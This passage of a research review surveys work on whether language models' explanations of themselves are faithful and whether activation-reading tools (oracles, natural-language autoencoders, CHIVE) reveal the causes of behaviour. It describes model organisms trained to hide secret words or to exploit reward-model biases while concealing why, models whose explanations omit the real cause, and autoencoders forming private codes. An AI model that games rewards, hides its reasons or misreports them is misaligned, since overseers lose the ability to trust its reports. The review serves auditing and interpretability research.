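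Atkinson and colleagues looked for the difference by removing the adapter's layers one after another. The later checkpoint's choices and reports responded to the removals five to six layers earlier in the network. The researchers suggest that the model can report a preference only if it stores the preference early enough for its existing mechanisms to put it into words. They tested this on a 40-layer model that had not learned to report accurately. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, which forced the model to store preferences early, made its reports much more faithful.

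### Comparing the reasons given with the reasons that mattered

Most model explanations are prose about a particular question, and there are no trained-in weights to check them against. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) instead measure the causes of a model's answers. They asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74% of the time, and when they swapped the candidates' genders, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character but never gender.

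Their score, causal concept faithfulness, compares two numbers for each concept *C* in a question:

- effect(*C*) = the average KL divergence between the model's answers after a change to *C* and its answers before
- mention(*C*) = how often the model's explanations imply that *C* influenced the answer

Faithfulness is the correlation between the two across the question's concepts. Another language model lists the concepts, edits the questions and reads the explanations.

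In one question, a rich man and a low-income man help with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked who is incompetent.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: mentions | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04 | 2% | 0.03 | 0% |
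| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o's faithfulness on this question is −0.34. Both models almost always answered that nobody could tell, and explained that the men's actions were ambiguous. But when Matton and colleagues removed the information about wealth, both often picked the man who asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently made them cautious, probably because of safety training, and the explanations left this out.

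GPT-3.5 scores 0.72 on the same question, although its explanations hardly ever mentioned wealth, which affected its answers nearly as much as the men's actions did. The score covers only three concepts, so a good match on one can outweigh a serious omission. A list of the influential concepts a model leaves out is therefore more useful than the score, and Matton and colleagues also stress such patterns.

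Average scores on questions about social bias were 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. On medical exam questions they were 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34, in the same order. Each average covers only 30 questions and has a wide margin of error, so the ranking of the models is uncertain. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated. Matton and colleagues suggest changing several concepts at once to address this.

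### Training models to explain themselves

If the effect of an intervention is measurable, it can also serve as a training example. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the results of two kinds of intervention on Qwen3-8B. One was an interchange intervention between two prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and the same prompt about Rome. The other removed a hint, such as "Hint: A", from a multiple-choice question. The explainer had to say whether the answer would change, and to what:

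| Explainer | Interchange intervention, fully correct | Removed hint, fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Li and colleagues conclude that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. Results on a third task, describing sparse autoencoder features of Llama-3.1-8B, suggest that the advantage comes from the explainer's similarity to the model it explains. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 on its own features, but the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77 on the same features, and Qwen3-8B scored 70. The reference descriptions for this task came from an automated method and contain errors, whereas the results of the interventions are exact.

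In these experiments the explainer is a fine-tuned copy, and the model it explains stays fixed. Training may change how the copy behaves, so its explanations could be accurate about the original and wrong about the copy. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Introspective Coupling* on questions with hints, moral judgements of Reddit stories, and refusals of requests. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and added a penalty for drifting away from that behaviour. The model still drifted somewhat. When its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time in the three tasks, although every training example described the old behaviour.

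Without the penalty, the explanations fitted the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues think most of the training examples have to stay true of the model as it changes. When they controlled the share of examples that matched the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared at 70% or more and disappeared at 60%. However, an experiment with different learning rates gave evidence against this account, so other factors probably matter too.

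The explanations also reflected what the model learned in further training. Guo and colleagues taught the model to answer nonsense questions without giving it any explanations of those answers. It correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from these questions 90.5% of the time. A model trained on the same explanations but not on the nonsense questions predicted these effects at chance level.

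### Where a correct report comes from

A report can be accurate without coming from the process it describes. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger to illustrate the difference. You know you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to infer it from your face or behaviour. Philosophers call this direct knowledge of your own state privileged access.

Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a model's accurate report about its internal state as introspection if that state helped cause the report. In their example, a model writes a sentence and then uses it to judge whether its temperature, a setting that controls how random its word choices are, is high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that people who learn they have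 a fever by reading a thermometer would also meet this definition. They require the model to use a method more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

Song and colleagues repeated the temperature test with four models. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature after writing a factual one, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models were at judging it.

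Trained-in preferences are a harder case for sceptics. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, argues that models fine-tuned to take risks need privileged access to describe themselves as risk-seeking. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call the experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result so far. But they point out that an outsider who can ask the model for choices can work out the weights behind them, just as the experimenters did. Atkinson and colleagues averaged 24 reports for each character but needed only 16 choices to estimate the weights actually used. Averaged reports would probably not meet the standard that Song and colleagues set, although a single report might do better because it takes less computation.

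Singh and colleagues also consider privileged access insufficient. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number exceeded a threshold. It would often be right, but nothing in it would represent its own processing. They apply this argument to an experiment in which Lindsey added the direction for a concept to the activity of Claude models, which sometimes reported the change. Singh and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and added trials that left the activity unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. In these trials too, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported that someone had altered their activity, so they may only have detected that something was unusual.

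Singh and colleagues offer a similarly modest explanation for the advantage that Li and colleagues found, arguing that a model naturally handles activity in its own format better than another model does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed.

For someone relying on a report, whether it would change if the decision process did matters more than how introspection is defined. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have taught their models to recite the weights as a side effect of teaching them to choose. Such a report could be accurate at first but stay the same after the model's preferences changed.

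Atkinson and colleagues call a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and they tested whether models use the same mechanisms to decide and to report. They trained 32 pairs of new adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter on top of the early checkpoint and the other on top of the late one. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports, then compared the two sets of estimates. The cosine similarity averaged 0.34 for adapters with faithful reports and 0.08 for the others. As a causal check, they switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured the effect on the other. Adapters with faithful reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the full effect.

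The similarity scores of the two groups overlap, so the test cannot reliably classify a single model. All the faithful adapters were built on the late checkpoint and all the unfaithful ones on the early checkpoint, so another difference between the checkpoints could have contributed to the result.

### Swapping the cause inside the model

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, sets a stricter standard for claiming that an explanation draws on the cause of a decision. Swapping the cause inside the model for another must move the explanation accordingly, and a matched swap that carries no information about the cause must not. The evidence is the difference:

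specificity = effect of the real swap − effect of the matched swap

The planted cause was a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. It made three small models choose that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. A fourth model followed it less often. When asked afterwards why they had chosen the answer, three models credited the expert in under 2% of cases, and the other did so in 6.4%. These omissions are ambiguous, because a model might use the expert's opinion when it composes an explanation and still not mention it.

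Eftekharizadeh therefore intervened on the models' activity while they prepared to explain. In one test, copying activity from the decision into the explanation moved the model's next-word probabilities by 0.194, where 1 is the effect of changing the expert's choice in the prompt. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had named a different answer moved them by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activity from elsewhere, regardless of which answer the expert had named.

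Another test looked for a direction in the activity that encoded which answer the expert had named. In Llama-3.2-3B, the directions predicted differences in activity almost perfectly (*R²* = 0.95). Erasing them had a larger effect on the explanation than erasing random directions with similar statistics, so the result would have looked like a success if this had been the only comparison. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, and the standard required them to reproduce clearly less than half.

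Only the fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed, and only when Eftekharizadeh replaced the encoded answer instead of erasing it. The real replacement changed the activity about 3 to 12 times as much as the matched ones did, which could explain the difference by itself. It also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model was explaining, so the effect may reflect agreement rather than the expert's particular choice.

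Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failures only that the use of the cause is "not established". The edits to the encoded answer changed one direction at one position, and the model could still read the expert's sentence in the prompt. Attribute weights learned in training would avoid this problem because they never appear in the prompt. An experimenter could replace the internal state that carries Macbeth's preferences with one that carries different weights for the same attributes, then check whether both the choices and the report change to match.

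## Testing activation-reading tools on planted and natural behaviours

Researchers can also look for the causes of a model's behaviour without asking the model. Activation-reading tools describe a model's activations (the lists of numbers that a layer computes for each token), often in plain language. Developers usually test these tools on model organisms, because the trainers know which behaviour they planted.

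### Secret words and hidden aims

One widely used set of model organisms plays the word game Taboo. Each model gives hints about a secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", but never states it. A tool passes if it names the secret word when given activations from text that doesn't contain the word.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses an organism with a hidden aim, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its trainers gave it invented documents about 52 biases of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why. An auditing agent, which can question the organism and use tools, has to discover that the organism knows it is exploiting such biases. A tool's score, called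 its uplift, is how much more often agents succeed with it than without it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. The user writes a question after some placeholder symbols, and the activations enter the oracle at those symbols. If *h* is the oracle's own activity at a placeholder and *v* is the activation to be read, the new activity is

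*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖

The scaling makes the inserted activation as large as *h*, whichever layer it came from.

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. The oracles had to answer questions about the instructions behind a conversation, answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words just before or after a passage. None of the training activations came from a model organism.

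The oracles named the secret word in Taboo models 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that secretly follow coded instructions, the oracles scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. On two of three secret-keeping tests, the oracles did at least as well as the best method that used only the model's text. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often guess wrong and do not express uncertainty.

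### Natural-language autoencoders

With an oracle, someone has to think of the right question. Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation without one. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study: a verbaliser, which writes a text from an activation, and a reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them as follows:

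1. **Warm start.** Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many passages of text. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns the reverse.
2. **Describe.** The verbaliser receives a new activation *h* and writes a description.
3. **Rebuild.** The reconstructor reads only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ*.
4. **Score.** The error is the squared distance ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².
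5. **Update.** The reconstructor learns to reduce the error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement to prefer descriptions that led to a small error, with a penalty for drifting from its earlier writing style. Training then returns to step 2.

The share of variance explained was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training. The reconstruction error does not depend on whether the description is true or even readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved.

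In the hidden-aim test, agents with an NLA could find the aim without access to the organism's training data, while sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not reliably help. The result depended on which layer the NLA read. Explanations from an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. When agents could search the organism's pretraining documents, including the invented ones, search worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

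### Secret words in the 2026 tests

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied released verbalisers to twelve Taboo models without retraining them. The verbalisers' explanations contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

A verbaliser might succeed by guessing from the text instead of reading the activation. To check this, Torrielli and colleagues gave identical text to models with different secret words. A model's own word appeared in the verbaliser's output at 12% to 25% of positions, while another model's word appeared at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

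In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activation from the Taboo model's and had the verbaliser describe the difference. They also trained verbalisers further, with a reward for naming the secret words of six organisms. On seven other organisms, the share of explanations containing the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma-3-12B. Some of the successes before this training were spurious, because the verbalisers often wrote "book" for every organism, including the one that hides that word.

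NLAs did less well on models trained to give harmful advice about money, medicine or sport. An agent using NLA descriptions averaged 2.67 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.18 for an activation oracle and 3.55 for an existing method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.80.

### Checking individual claims

An explanation may contain the right word among many wrong statements. In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, audited a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B claim by claim. The audit measures reconstruction by the cosine similarity between the rebuilt and original activations, adjusted for chance:

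*r* = (similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the average similarity between mismatched pairs. For example, a floor of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.92 would give *r* = 0.84, the NLA's score.

Dingeto then changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and rebuilt the activation. If the similarity in the example fell to 0.90, *r* would fall by 0.04. Dingeto counted a claim as grounded if *r* fell by more than a chosen threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

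The other 98% of the claims were not necessarily false, because a true claim may add nothing that the rest of the explanation lacks. In a control, the test also detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time, so Dingeto calls the figure of about 2% a lower bound. Other evidence also suggests that the score mostly reflects the general topic. Reconstruction still worked after paraphrasing but became much worse when Dingeto masked the content words, and simple classifiers recovered specific facts from the activations only about a third as well as they recovered the topic.

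Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a similar pattern in an NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. Claims about themes were more often true than claims about details, and true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training, even though reconstruction improved.

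Dingeto also trained NLAs on small models whose input came from templates, so every fact in it was known. In all five standard runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false wording that the reconstructor relied on. For instance, the verbaliser might write "lamp" whenever the story contained a mirror. A separately trained reconstructor mostly ignored this wording, and the share of coded claims that affected the result fell from 53–89% to 8–23%.

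Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased and translated their NLAs' explanations and found little sign of hidden codes, because reconstruction barely got worse. However, if the word "lamp" carried a code, a paraphrase that kept the word would also keep the code, so a separately trained reconstructor is a better check.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even a grounded claim may not explain anything. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, published in October 2026 by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, gives a hypothetical description that makes two claims about a state. The first is that the state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the second is that it is a decision to break bad news gently. The first claim identifies the state, and the reconstructor may need nothing else. The second is about what the state does. The reconstruction score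 would be just as good if the second claim were replaced with a false one whose wording led to a similar activation.

Anthropic announced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that readers will take such descriptions as testimony about why a model acted.

Interventions can provide some of the missing evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description to mention a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a change in the model's activity. This affected the rhyme about half the time. In another test, they edited a description to say that even numbers were penalised rather than rewarded, and the model chose odd numbers more often. Šekrst and Geld accept that these states influence the output, but argue that the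 state in the number test could represent the task instructions rather than a belief about rewards.

One recommendation is to test a sample of claims about a state's role by intervention and report them separately from claims that only identify the state. Developers should also publish how often checkable claims are false, and require stronger evidence when more depends on the answer. But interventions are hardest to interpret where auditors most want help, such as when a model may suspect that it is being tested. Making prompts more realistic reduced the signs of this suspicion in NLA descriptions, but the same would happen if the activations only encoded how artificial a prompt looked.

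A tool can pass a planted test by identifying information in a model's activations, such as a secret word, without showing that the information causes the model's behaviour. In the hidden-aim test, an agent succeeded by showing that the model organism knew about reward-model biases, but it didn't have to show that this knowledge caused the organism to put chocolate in a recipe.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

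Another kind of test is directly about causes. An explanation has counterfactual simulatability if it helps someone predict what the model would do on altered inputs. The experimenter can check these predictions by running the model on those inputs, without needing to know the causal structure inside it.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, used this idea to test tools on behaviours that nobody had deliberately planted. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds and investigates such behaviours in four steps:

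1. **Sample.** The model under study gives 30 responses to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Claude Opus 4.6 looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes-or-no question that detects it in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** An agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 10 to 15 times, and collects 30 new responses after each edit. Another model applies the same yes-or-no question to every response.
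4. **Verify.** An LLM judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to *a* and *b*, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. The agent concluded that the original names had caused the mistake.

Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effect of each edit as ground truth, rather than the agent's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. They turn each edit into a claim that it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. With 30 responses before the edit and 30 after, the standard error of the change is at most 13 points, so chance is very unlikely to produce a change of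 50. The true effect could be larger than a measured change of 15, but the researchers also repeated the edits and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that did not hold up.

They then gave a predictor, another language model, the original transcript and one claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also call an activation-reading tool up to five times. None could run the edit or change the model's activity. The table shows AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B:

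| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool gave Gemini better predictions than reading the transcript did, and two made its predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, for other numbers of tool calls, and when the researchers put back the claims they had filtered out for quality. In earlier work, all three kinds of tool had helped on planted behaviours, although SAEs helped find the hidden aim only when their training data included the invented documents.

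### Why the tools did not help

The tools did influence the predictors. In one case, Gemma answered a question about the streaming site Twitch by looking up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and "xqc" is also the name of one. After reading these descriptions, the predictor wrongly lowered its probability, from 0.56 to 0.32, that changing the default would matter.

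In other cases the descriptions helped, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. NLA descriptions made Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% when the edit had no effect, and fell from 73% to 63% when the edit changed the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. NLA descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Hints of a link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction improved AUROC by just 0.001.

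It is unclear whether the activations lack information about causes or the tools fail to extract it. The tests covered only tools that read activations, so methods that examine weights or circuits might do better. The best possible score is also unknown, since some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edit.

The test may also favour reading the transcript. Every behaviour depends on something in the prompt that an experimenter can edit, and most of the behaviours are simple, such as making a coding mistake. In *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the work, one of the researchers comments that tools should be most useful where such edits are difficult. For example, it's hard to write a realistic scenario in which a model could kill someone, so changing the prompt may not show whether the model behaved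 well only because it suspected a test.

The researcher still considers the result evidence against the tools' reliability, because the tools could plausibly have helped. Anthropic uses similar tools in the safety reports it publishes with new models. In a blog post about the work, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on the tools as only "suggestive evidence". They also point out that most case studies in these reports do not show how much a reader could have learned from the transcript alone.

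### Training models on the edits

CHIVE's results can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims about its own behaviour, each labelled with the correct yes-or-no answer. They then tested it on a different task, predicting whether removing a hint from a prompt would change its answer. Before training, it answered yes almost every time, which gave 50% accuracy. After training, accuracy was about 87% when the hint was a user's opinion on a moral question and 65% when it was a suggested answer to an exam question. On new CHIVE claims, the trained model did about as well as Opus 4.8 working from the transcript.

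This improvement does not require the model to examine its own internal state. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same claims about Qwen, predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. Li and colleagues had used the same pair of models on a narrower task and found that a model explains itself better than another model can. The reason for the difference between these results is unknown. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce training data for a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B.

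Training models to write full explanations worked less well. The researchers asked other models to predict the effects of edits using these explanations. Weaker models predicted better with the explanations than without them, but stronger ones did worse, because the explanations often described the effects wrongly, in confident terms. An explanation's simulatability score therefore depends on how well its reader can predict without it.

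### From planted behaviours to natural ones

The Taboo tests show that tools can extract information that is missing from the text. This is encouraging for natural cases in which a model represents something it does not mention, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. But fine-tuning on a single behaviour may make the planted concept unusually prominent. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a Taboo word can be found by looking for a concept that is active just before the model replies but appears nowhere in the prompt. This would not help with randomNum, where the cause was two words in the prompt.

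Trainers can make planted concepts less conspicuous by adding ordinary conversation to the training data. Such conversation made up 90% of the training mixture for the Taboo models used to test activation oracles, and the oracles still found some of the secret words. Nobody knows whether a secret that arose naturally would be easier or harder to detect than these planted ones.

The Taboo tests and CHIVE differ in their tasks as well as in whether the behaviours are planted or natural. The Taboo tests require identifying what a model is hiding, while CHIVE requires judging whether a particular edit would change what the model does. A tool might be good at the first task and bad at the second wherever the behaviour came from, so the CHIVE results don't establish that the tools work on planted behaviours and fail on natural ones.

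Researchers could separate these explanations by asking CHIVE's questions about planted behaviours. For example, they could train a model to make a certain coding mistake only when a function's parameters have particular names, mix in ordinary conversations during training, and ask predictors whether renaming the parameters would prevent the mistake. If the tools helped with this mistake but not with natural mistakes of the same kind, their success would probably depend on the behaviour being planted. If they failed on both, the problem would more likely be that they identify what a model represents but not what those representations cause.
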